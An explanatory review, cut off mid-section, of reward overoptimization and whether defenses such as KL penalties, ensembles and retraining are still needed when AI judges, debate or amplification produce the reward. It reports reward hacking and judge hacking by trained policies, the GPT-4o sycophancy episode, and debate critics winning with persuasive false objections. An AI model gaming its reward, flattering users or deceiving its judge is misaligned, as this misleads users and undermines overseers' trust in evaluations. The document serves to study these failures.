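# Whether Defenses Against Reward Overoptimization Are Still Needed When AI Helps Produce the Reward

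## How rewards are produced and what overoptimization is

Reward overoptimization is a training failure in which an AI model's measured score keeps rising while its real performance stalls and then falls. It happens because developers seldom have a formula for what they want, so they train the model on a substitute score, and with enough training the model can learn to exploit that score's errors. Researchers first measured the problem in language models that learned from people's preferences, and most of the known defenses date from that work. Since then, developers have handed more of the scoring to AI systems, which grade answers, criticize them, or argue over them before a verdict. People disagree about whether the old defenses are still worth using when AI helps produce the score.

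### Training against a learned reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces an output and receives a number, called the reward. An optimizer then adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. Sometimes a program can compute the reward, for instance by comparing a mathematics answer with a known solution or by running tests on code. This is called a verifiable reward. Most useful tasks don't have one, as Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei pointed out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), so people have to supply the reward.

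The standard way to train a language model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe the steps in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. They sample pairs of responses from it and ask people which response in each pair is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, on these preference labels to give any response a single score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that score well. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person picks response A over response B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. This probability depends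 only on the difference between the two scores, so a score has no meaning on its own. If A scores one point higher than B, the person has about a 73 percent chance of picking A.

A proxy reward is a training score that stands in for what the developer wants. Checking whether the policy has really improved requires a gold reward, which is a more trusted score, or the ground truth, that is never used for training. Overoptimization is continuing to train after the gold reward has stopped rising with the proxy reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) charted in detail how the gold reward rises and then falls as the policy is optimized against the proxy. Overoptimization results from reward hacking, in which the policy gains proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a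 good measure once it becomes a target.

In April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it three days later because the model validated almost anything a user wrote, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. It congratulated one user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Part of the reward came from a reward model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and in training that part overpowered the primary rewards. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and test users preferred it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Seven years earlier, Christiano and colleagues had warned of nearly the same failure, in which a model trained to maximize user-reported satisfaction might manipulate users into giving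 high ratings.

Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. In Lambert's account, an overoptimized policy gets better at earning the proxy reward on both training prompts and new ones, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal.

Random error in the proxy does not by itself explain why true quality can fall while the proxy score rises. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Gao and colleagues show that an output with proxy score s then has an expected true quality of s × V/(V + N), where V is the variance of quality and N the variance of the noise. If the variances are equal, expected true quality rises by half as much as the proxy score. For true quality to fall, the proxy has to become wrong in a new way as the policy changes. In their example, if longer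 answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers well past the range where that held. Ackermann and colleagues likewise argue that responses late in training no longer resemble the ones the reward model learned from, so its scores become inaccurate.

A reward model can also match its labels perfectly and still mislead, because the labels may differ from what people want on reflection. The GPT-4o episode looks partly like this, since test users preferred the flattering version. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave this mismatch out. AI assistance is aimed most directly at narrowing it, by helping the overseer see what an unaided person would miss. The defenses that came out of RLHF mostly address the mismatch between a learned evaluator and its labels.

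### Measuring the pressure and limiting it

Researchers usually track how far training has gone with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's. They sample outputs from the trained policy, calculate how many times more likely each one is than under the starting model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Identical models have a divergence of zero. If every sampled output has become a thousand times more likely, the divergence is about 6.9, in units called nats.

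Best-of-n applies the same kind of pressure with less compute. It leaves the model unchanged, draws n outputs, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for a thousand samples and about 10 for sixty thousand. These values do not compare well across methods, however. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, and they caution that a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little divergence.

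The most common defense is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the policy's divergence from the starting model. Moving away from that model therefore helps only when it raises the reward by more than the penalty. Lambert calls the penalty the main control in practice. A reward-model ensemble scores each output with several reward models and combines the scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest, so that a bad output scores high only if all the models overrate it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents ensembles as a way to build uncertainty into the reward. Early stopping ends training near the peak of the gold reward. Retraining the evaluator means updating the reward model with new judgments of the policy's current outputs. Hardening means training the evaluator on attempts to exploit it until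 they stop working.

Each defense has an obvious weakness. Early stopping needs a gold reward to show where the peak is, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, stress that nobody can locate it on tasks without ground truth. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, warns that even with retraining, a policy may find new errors faster than people can correct the old ones.

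### One question under four reward sources

AI-assisted oversight is any method in which AI helps produce the evaluation. These methods are easiest to compare on a single case. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the question "Where should I go on vacation?" as an example. Suppose the policy recommends Bali to someone who has no valid passport.

With direct human labels, a rater compares Bali with another answer, such as Alaska, and picks Bali because it is warmer, without thinking of the passport. Developers train a reward model on thousands of such choices, and it then scores the policy's answers without a person involved. The reward model is the part the policy can exploit. If raters tended to prefer lavish descriptions of beaches, the policy can keep earning reward for them long after they have stopped helping anyone choose.

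A single AI judge can replace the human rater. The judge is a language model that reads the question and the answer, and its verdict is the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a term that also covers training an ordinary reward model on preference labels from an AI model. Kenton and colleagues sample their judge eight times per answer and average the votes, so an answer that the judge accepts six times out of eight earns 0.75. Other developers give the judge a rubric, a list of written criteria to mark as met or unmet. A rubric for the vacation question might include the total cost and the travel documents, which would prompt the judge to look for the passport. The weak component is the judge, which developers often keep frozen (unchanged) while the policy trains. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026)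 observe that the judge's blind spots carry over into the reward, and the policy can learn to exploit them. This kind of reward hacking is called judge hacking.

Debate adds an opponent. In the version of Irving and colleagues, two models play a zero-sum game in which each states an answer and they then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks a winner. Suppose the question is where to travel, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge has to assess only the line of argument that two capable opponents found most worth contesting, rather than every consideration about every destination. In a common simplification, one model answers and a second,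 the critic, argues against the answer or checks it before the judge decides. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, where one model defends its own answer to the judge unopposed.

The critic is also a weakness. It is rewarded for persuading the judge, so a persuasive false objection earns as much reward as a true one. For example, a critic could invent a passport problem for a traveler who has none. Kenton and colleagues had to cap the length of the critic's messages to keep it from winning this way. Debate also tends to bring back a learned evaluator. Because human judges are slow and expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict their verdicts and letting it decide most debates. That predictor is again a reward model, trained on verdicts on debates instead of labels on answers.

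Amplification strengthens the overseer by letting it split a question into parts and delegate them to AI assistants. For the vacation, the overseer might ask one assistant what each trip would cost, another what the weather will be like, and a third which documents the traveler needs, and then weigh the answers. Christiano and colleagues give a larger example, a choice between two designs for a city's transit system, where the parts include usefulness, cost and risk, and each part splits further. Here the exploitable component is a sub-answer. If the assistant on documents wrongly reports that no passport is needed, the overseer uses that answer and endorses Bali with more confidence than before. FAR.AI's essay raises the possibility that one adversarial sub-answer could corrupt the rest of the tree of questions and answers.

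The optimization pressure on the sub-answers depends on how the policy learns. In the 2018 experiments, the policy learned to imitate the amplified overseer's answers, so training put little pressure on it to find the overseer's mistakes. But Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications developers would learn a reward function from the amplified overseer and train the policy to maximize it. Amplification would then be as exposed to overoptimization as the other methods.

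### Accuracy on ordinary outputs and on selected ones

Whether AI assistance makes the old defenses unnecessary involves two questions. The first is whether assistance makes verdicts more accurate on ordinary outputs, meaning those from a model that hasn't been trained against the evaluator. The second is whether the verdicts stay accurate on outputs that training or sampling has selected because they score well.

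A judge that is accurate on single attempts can still be unreliable when it is used to pick the best of many. Suppose a problem is so hard that all of a model's attempts are wrong, and the judge mistakenly passes one wrong attempt in a hundred. The judge is 99 percent accurate on a single attempt. But if the model makes a thousand attempts, we keep the one that scores highest, and the judge's errors are independent, the judge will almost certainly have passed a wrong attempt. If AI assistance cuts the error rate to one in a thousand, the chance that at least one wrong attempt passes is still about 63 percent. A wrong attempt is less likely to be selected when many of the attempts are correct, since those pass too, but hard problems are the ones for which people want assisted oversight.

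Conversely, an opponent might add little to a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers and still matter a great deal in training, because it objects to each new trick as the policy discovers it. Kenton and colleagues argue for something close to this. Much of the earlier work on debate tested judges on arguments from models that had not been trained to debate, with mixed results, whereas they argue that the main benefit comes during training. They ran their experiments on mathematics, where they could hold back the correct answers to use as the gold reward and also train a separate policy directly on those answers as an approximate upper reference line.

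### Three answers on offer

The most hopeful view is that AI assistance makes the defenses redundant. If verdicts come close enough to the truth, the highest-scoring outputs are the best ones, and a KL penalty only keeps the policy away from them. The case for debate can lead to this view. Irving and colleagues conjecture that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, so that both sides do best by being honest under optimal play, and they prove a theorem about how hard a question such play could settle before an idealized judge. But they expect debate to need other methods alongside it, and write that it "is not designed as a solution to robustness issues."

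Another answer is that the oversight method is itself the defense. Kenton and colleagues think debate has a better chance of keeping up with more capable models than either updating the reward model during training or constraining the optimization, because the critic is the policy itself in another role and improves along with it, unlike a KL penalty. But they had to cap the length of the critic's output, which counts against the strong form of this view, that debate needs no other defense.

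The remaining answer is that developers need both, which FAR.AI argued in a 2023 essay. FAR.AI assumes that any model that helps train another will have exploitable errors, and that when the helper supplies the reward, training rewards the other model for exploiting them. It rates the risk of exploitation as high for debate and related methods, the same as for RLHF, though it calls the ratings subjective. The best evidence at the time came from the board game Go, where an adversary trained with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman program, beat it 97 percent of the time. That adversary was trained only to defeat KataGo, whereas a policy trained on many tasks under a KL penalty is optimized much less directly to find exploits. The result therefore shows that strong systems can have serious weaknesses, but not that ordinary training will find them.

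The last two answers disagree largely about which of two skills grows faster during training. Debate through self-play makes a single model better at finding flaws in answers, but the same updates also make it better at finding flaws in the judge. The method can guard against overoptimization on its own if the first skill grows faster, but it needs outside defenses if the second does.

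## Experiments on reward models trained from preference labels

To track true quality over a training run, researchers need reliable estimates at many points in the run, for every reward model they compare. Getting that many estimates from human raters is too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of human raters, and most later experiments of this kind have done the same.

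### A model in place of the raters

Their gold reward was the 6-billion-parameter reward model behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. A policy built on GPT-3 wrote two answers to each prompt, the gold model scored both, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons and kept 10,000 for validation. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. Then they optimized the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tracked the gold score.

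The "human" in this experiment was therefore a model, and the proxies learned from its labels, as in one common form of RLAIF. The experiment shows that a policy can overoptimize a reward model trained on an AI's labels, even if we assume that the AI's own verdict is what the developer wants. However, the experiment did not include training a policy directly against the larger model.

One example from Gao and colleagues shows that the gold model also made errors. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge," which the gold model scored at 0.48. With a hundred to a thousand, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With thirty thousand, it picked a sentence about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Scores for single prompts vary like this, and the smooth curves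 appear only when the researchers average over many prompts.

### The two formulas

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting model, and set the starting model's gold reward to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α determines the early gains, and β determines the later losses. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the proxy's failures on outputs unlike its training data. They attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to random noise.

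The researchers found these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fit best, so they are not derived from theory. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start of training, because its slope there is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to 1,000 samples, accurately predicted the gold reward up to 60,000.

With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives a gold reward that peaks at d = α/2β = 2, where it equals α²/4β = 1. Since d is the square root of the divergence, the peak is at a divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 148 samples. By d = 4 the gold reward has fallen back to zero. If a better evaluator halved β, the peak would move to d = 4 and the gold reward there would be 2. The gold reward would still decline after that peak, and beyond d = 8 the policy would again be worse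 than the starting model.

Postponing the peak can still be enough if optimization stops before reaching it. Reaching d = 4 with best-of-n takes about 24 million samples per prompt, which is impractical. Reinforcement learning can go to much larger divergences. Its peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a modest change in the coefficients moves it a long way. Raising α/β from 3 to 4, for example, moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 55 nats to about 400.

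### Size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were more robust to overoptimization. With best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. With reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy, and only β changed, falling as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues could use these trends to predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

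More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially. Above the threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster.

Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, expecting the larger one to overoptimize sooner. The larger policy started out better and so gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. If this held generally, it would be good news for supervising strong models with weaker evaluators, but the comparison covers only two policy sizes. The researchers also thought their models were too weak to manipulate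 a proxy deliberately, and warned that the scaling laws may no longer hold once models can.

The researchers trained policies with several KL penalty strengths and compared them at equal divergence. The penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. A stronger penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as early stopping would. If so, a penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak but cannot raise the peak, and setting it well requires knowing where the peak is, just as early stopping does. The researchers left the penalty out of all their other runs, though they cautioned that their result might depend heavily on the training settings.

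### Ensembles

Raising the peak gold reward requires a better reward model, and training a larger one is expensive. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether several small reward models could be used together instead. They rebuilt the setup from open models, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and reproduced the rise and fall of the gold reward. They then trained five copies of each proxy on the same data, varying only the random seed. Human annotators in such work often agree only 60 to 75 percent of the time, so the researchers ran the experiments both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels flipped.

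They combined the five scores in three ways. Mean optimization takes the average, worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance among the five from the average. Suppose four models score a bad answer at 0 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 6, while all five score a good answer at 1. The average ranks the bad answer higher, by 1.2 to 1. Worst-case optimization gives the bad answer 0, and subtracting half the variance gives it about −1.7. The good answer still scores 1 under both methods, so both rank it higher.

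The experiments largely matched this example. With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles reached a final gold reward about 30 percent higher than a single proxy did on average with clean labels, and about 75 percent higher with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but plain averaging did when the labels were noisy.

With PPO and no KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without visibly hurting performance, and the gold reward stayed near its best level even when the researchers extended training to 10,000 steps. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, twenty times as large, and the policy then performed significantly worse. In this setup, the ensemble makes the reward harder to exploit, so a much smaller penalty is enough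 to prevent the remaining overoptimization.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They studied summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries faithful to the article. For the first two tasks, they used preferences from human annotators instead of a gold model. They also made the ensemble members differ more, training 25 reward models for each task and model size by pretraining a language model five times from scratch and fine-tuning each version five times.

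The 25 models' accuracies on held-out examples were usually within about a percentage point of one another. The models differed more when one of them selected outputs and the others scored them. All the others gave the selected outputs lower scores than the selecting model did, but models from the same pretraining run still scored them too high, while models from other runs scored them much lower. An ensemble from a single pretraining run therefore misses many errors that an ensemble from several runs would catch. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of many summaries of Reddit posts, the selected summary beat the starting model's 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90 percent with an ensemble from five.

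Even the varied ensembles had errors that all members shared, and policies exploited them:

- In the assistant task, about 8 percent of answers in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike. After training, about half of the policy's answers were lists.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. They also copied far more from the original post.
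- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that asserts less has fewer chances to be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by noting that ensemble members disagree mainly about cases close to the boundary between good and bad answers. Training pushes the policy toward regions far from the reward models' training data, where the members can all extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction, and their agreement can then be mistaken for confidence.

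The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Coste and colleagues added label noise by flipping labels at random, which gives the five models no common pattern to extend. Human labels do contain such patterns, such as a slight preference for length. The lists are harder to explain this way because annotators did not favor them. Some of the shared errors presumably come from the models' similar architecture and pretraining text. An ensemble protects against mistakes that its members make independently, and the same limit would apply to a panel of AI judges trained on much the same text.

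Eisenstein and colleagues also found that researchers can miss some overoptimization when the gold reward shares its training data with the proxy, because the two can share errors. Their main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies. When they evaluated the policies again with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data, they found reduced quality in more of the training runs.

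### Later replications

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model, in methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) that train the policy directly to favor the preferred answer in each pair. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on Reddit summaries, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the evaluator. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. When the policy was only loosely constrained to stay close to that model, quality often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fit these curves well.

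Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. If a dataset contains two contradictory comparisons, one with answer A preferred to B and the other with B preferred to A, and none involving answer C, then a policy that chooses A and B equally often minimizes the DPO loss. So does a policy that always answers C, which nobody has rated.

Gao and colleagues left no clean answer to how much optimization a given amount of data can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. It models the quality of answers as draws from a normal distribution. The highest of m draws lies on average about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, so the benefit of choosing from more answers grows very slowly. From this, the paper proves that the gain in gold reward can be at most on the order of √min(log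 M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the data no longer provide information to support further optimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gold reward reached by best-of-n depends on the number of comparisons, M. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward followed √log M closely. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about equally well, but for the larger ones √log M fit clearly better. If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 percent. Developers should therefore raise the KL limit no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy.

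*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used proxies that more closely resemble the AI judges developers now use. The proxies were language models that read two stories and write a verdict, either immediately or after some reasoning. The gold reward was a 32-billion-parameter judge that was fine-tuned on Reddit votes and agreed with 79 percent of held-out votes. The proxies had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and learned from the gold judge's verdicts. The policy then wrote pairs of stories, a proxy picked the story it judged better in each pair, and the researchers updated the policy with DPO.

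At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy. A policy trained with one fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at 803 on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, then fell to 501. By then, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge had reached 542. In the researchers' tests, the off-the-shelf version had agreed with the gold judge only 60 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the fine-tuned one. Increasing the judge's size still helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

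These results support the distinction between a judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs and its reliability on outputs that training has selected. They are weaker evidence about reasoning itself, because Raychev and colleagues trained the reasoning judges and the immediate-answer judges with different methods. Their gold judge also answered immediately, which may have favored proxies that did the same. A small follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

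### Conditions for carrying the results over

Gao and colleagues kept each proxy fixed while the policy trained, and their curves assume as much. They did work out what retraining should do. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, and suppose α and β stay the same throughout. Adding up k rounds of length d/k gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

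so retraining adds βd log k to the gold reward. The second round adds 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining over four rounds with small models, collecting new labels on the current policy's answers each time. After one round, the gold reward collapsed below zero at divergences above about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive. The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and every method they tried left some overoptimization. Pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time worked best. Policies trained further from an overoptimized version often failed to recover, so retraining is better at preventing overoptimization than at reversing it. In debate, the evaluator is even less fixed because the opponent changes with every update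 to the policy, so a single β may not describe the whole run.

The formulas also depend on what kind of errors the evaluator makes. Optimizing against an imperfect proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but best-of-n can do no harm because the proxy still ranks the samples correctly. The paper also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on selecting among samples. Depending on the conditions, quality in that work can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline at once, or decline and then recover.

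In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the errors grew as the policy's answers moved away from the answers the proxy had learned from. A language model merely prompted to act as a judge has no such set of answers. If it has a blind spot close to the policy's ordinary behavior, the policy may reach it with very little divergence, and a KL penalty would then give little protection. Smooth curves of this sort may also fail to describe errors that are rare but enormous, which theorists call heavy-tailed.

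KL divergence is a poor common measure of optimization across methods. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning still peaked at a higher gold reward. The proxy score is harder to use with AI-assisted oversight, because a share of a judge's votes cannot exceed 1, whereas a reward model's score has no upper limit. KL divergence is also harder to interpret there. A policy that learns to debate moves away from the starting model both in the answers it gives and in how it argues for them, and a single figure in nats covers both. A KL limit tuned on ordinary RLHF therefore cannot simply be reused for debate. A fairer comparison uses the same gold reward for both methods and records how high it rises and how much of the gain remains when training ends.

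## Theoretical arguments about optimizing against assisted evaluators

In the simple case described earlier, a proxy score is true value plus independent, normally distributed error. If both have a standard deviation of 1, a developer who draws 100 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one gets an average score of about 3.55, with true value and error each contributing about 1.77. If AI assistance cuts the error's standard deviation to 0.5, the selected output's average score falls to about 2.80, but its average true value rises to about 2.24, and error contributes only about 0.56.

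In this toy model, more selection always helps. Drawing 10,000 outputs instead of 100 raises the true value of the unassisted evaluator's pick to about 2.72, which is more than the assisted evaluator gets from 100. A KL penalty would only lower the true value by limiting selection, whether a person or an AI produced the reward. More selection always helps here because extreme errors are very rare and errors are no larger for bad outputs than for good ones. Real evaluators may violate either condition.

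### Rare but enormous errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are an example, since a single day can outweigh years of ordinary days. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy rather than from true value, these policies are no more useful than the starting model.

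Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces an output with a huge error. Suppose the starting model's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³. Outputs that score above 1,000 then appear once in a billion tries. A policy that produces them once in a hundred tries gains at least 10 points of average reward, at a divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that produces outputs scoring above a million once in 100,000 tries also gains at least 10 points, at a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. Larger errors therefore take less divergence to exploit. If the probability fell off exponentially, as e^−t, each policy would need a divergence of about 10 nats.

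The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely rise together under a fixed penalty weight, and true value might rise too. They worry more about developers who cap the divergence or keep adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence near a target. Once the average reward is large, making the rare errors more severe raises it more than improving ordinary answers does.

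They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, using 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous case involving random strings. A direct search for high-scoring strings found nothing dangerous. A policy that produced the search's best string 1 percent of the time would have diverged by about 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 points of reward.

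An AI judge that answers yes or no, or whose reward is a share of votes, can't overrate an answer by more than 1. This bound rules out failures caused by heavy-tailed errors, so such errors are mainly a concern for judges that give open-ended scores and for reward models trained on a judge's labels. But capping the reward has a drawback when true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to increase its largest gains or reduce its largest losses beyond the cap.

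A KL penalty can fail even when the judge's errors are bounded. Suppose a judge passes half of the starting model's answers, and always passes a certain kind of worthless answer that the starting model gives once in a million tries. A policy that gives only that kind of answer has a divergence of log 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, and gains 0.5 in average reward. The penalty outweighs this gain only if its weight is above 0.036. But a penalty that strong also outweighs the gain from an equally rare kind of good answer that earns the same reward, since the divergence is the same.

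Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the KL penalty lets true value rise without limit. Their measurements suggest that reward models do have light-tailed errors, yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of true value, because whatever produces a large error also tends to make the output worse.

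Their work includes an example in which a proxy is unbiased and has no heavy tail, but still fails. Outputs of middling value, between −1 and 1, get a random error with a standard deviation of 2, while all other outputs get the correct score. Selecting for very high scores then mostly finds middling outputs with lucky errors, because excellent outputs are even rarer. The expected true value never exceeds 1, however hard the developer selects. AI judges could easily have errors of this kind. A judge may reliably recognize excellent and terrible answers but score plausible ones erratically, and its average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

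### What correlation can guarantee

Developers rarely know how an evaluator's errors relate to true value, but they can estimate how well its scores correlate with trusted ones on the starting model's outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking using this correlation, r. A proxy is any reward with a positive r on the starting model's behavior, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the starting model's. This is a stricter test than overoptimization, because a model's true reward can fall well below its peak and still be higher than the starting model's.

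They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are in standard deviations, measured on the starting policy's outputs. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is one less than the average, over the new policy's outputs, of how many times more likely each output has become. If each of those outputs has become a thousand times more likely, the chi-squared divergence is 999, while the KL divergence is only 6.9.

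For best-of-n with normally distributed scores, the bound guarantees an improvement with 10 samples if r is above about 0.67. With 100 samples, r has to be above 0.93, and with 1,000 samples, above 0.99. In the toy model, r is 0.71 for the unassisted evaluator and 0.89 for the assisted one, so both have a guarantee at 10 samples and neither has one at 100, although true value keeps rising for both. The bound is pessimistic because it has to hold for the worst arrangement of errors that the correlation allows. If nothing is known about the errors beyond the evaluator's accuracy on ordinary outputs, each tenfold increase in samples requires a much more accurate evaluator to keep the guarantee.

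The bound suggests penalizing chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence, because chi-squared divergence grows much faster when the policy produces outputs that the starting model almost never would. In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, the starting model had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty instead raised it from 16.37 to 16.81, and training with the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between the KL runs. The "true" reward was a larger reward model. The researchers did not train a policy on it for comparison because they found that it too could be hacked.

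The difference was larger in tasks with many steps. The usual penalty compares the policy with the starting model one action at a time. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy gave slightly less insulin at each step because the proxy reward counted the cost of insulin. Each action looked ordinary, but the patients' glucose drifted far out of the healthy range. Applying the penalty to the distribution of situations the policy reaches, called its occupancy measure, worked much better. True reward, in thousands, was −72.6 for the starting policy, −73.4 with the usual KL penalty and −47.6 with a chi-squared penalty on occupancy. Training directly on the true reward gave −43.4.

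For a single reply to a prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once developers train language models over many turns or with tools. A debate also has several turns, so a penalty on each message may miss a gradual shift in where the debates end up.

### The equilibrium argument for debate

Debate rewards the policy for an answer that the judge still rates highly after the most damaging reply the opponent can find, rather than for the answer the judge rates highest without hearing a reply. An error by the judge therefore helps a wrong answer only if no available reply exposes the error. This resembles taking the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models, with replies in place of the models, except that the opponent can learn new replies during training.

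Irving and colleagues make the case with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can solve problems in the class P. If one model offers an answer with evidence for the judge to check, the judge can settle problems in NP. Each further turn of debate adds another level to this hierarchy of classes. With a polynomial number of turns, optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

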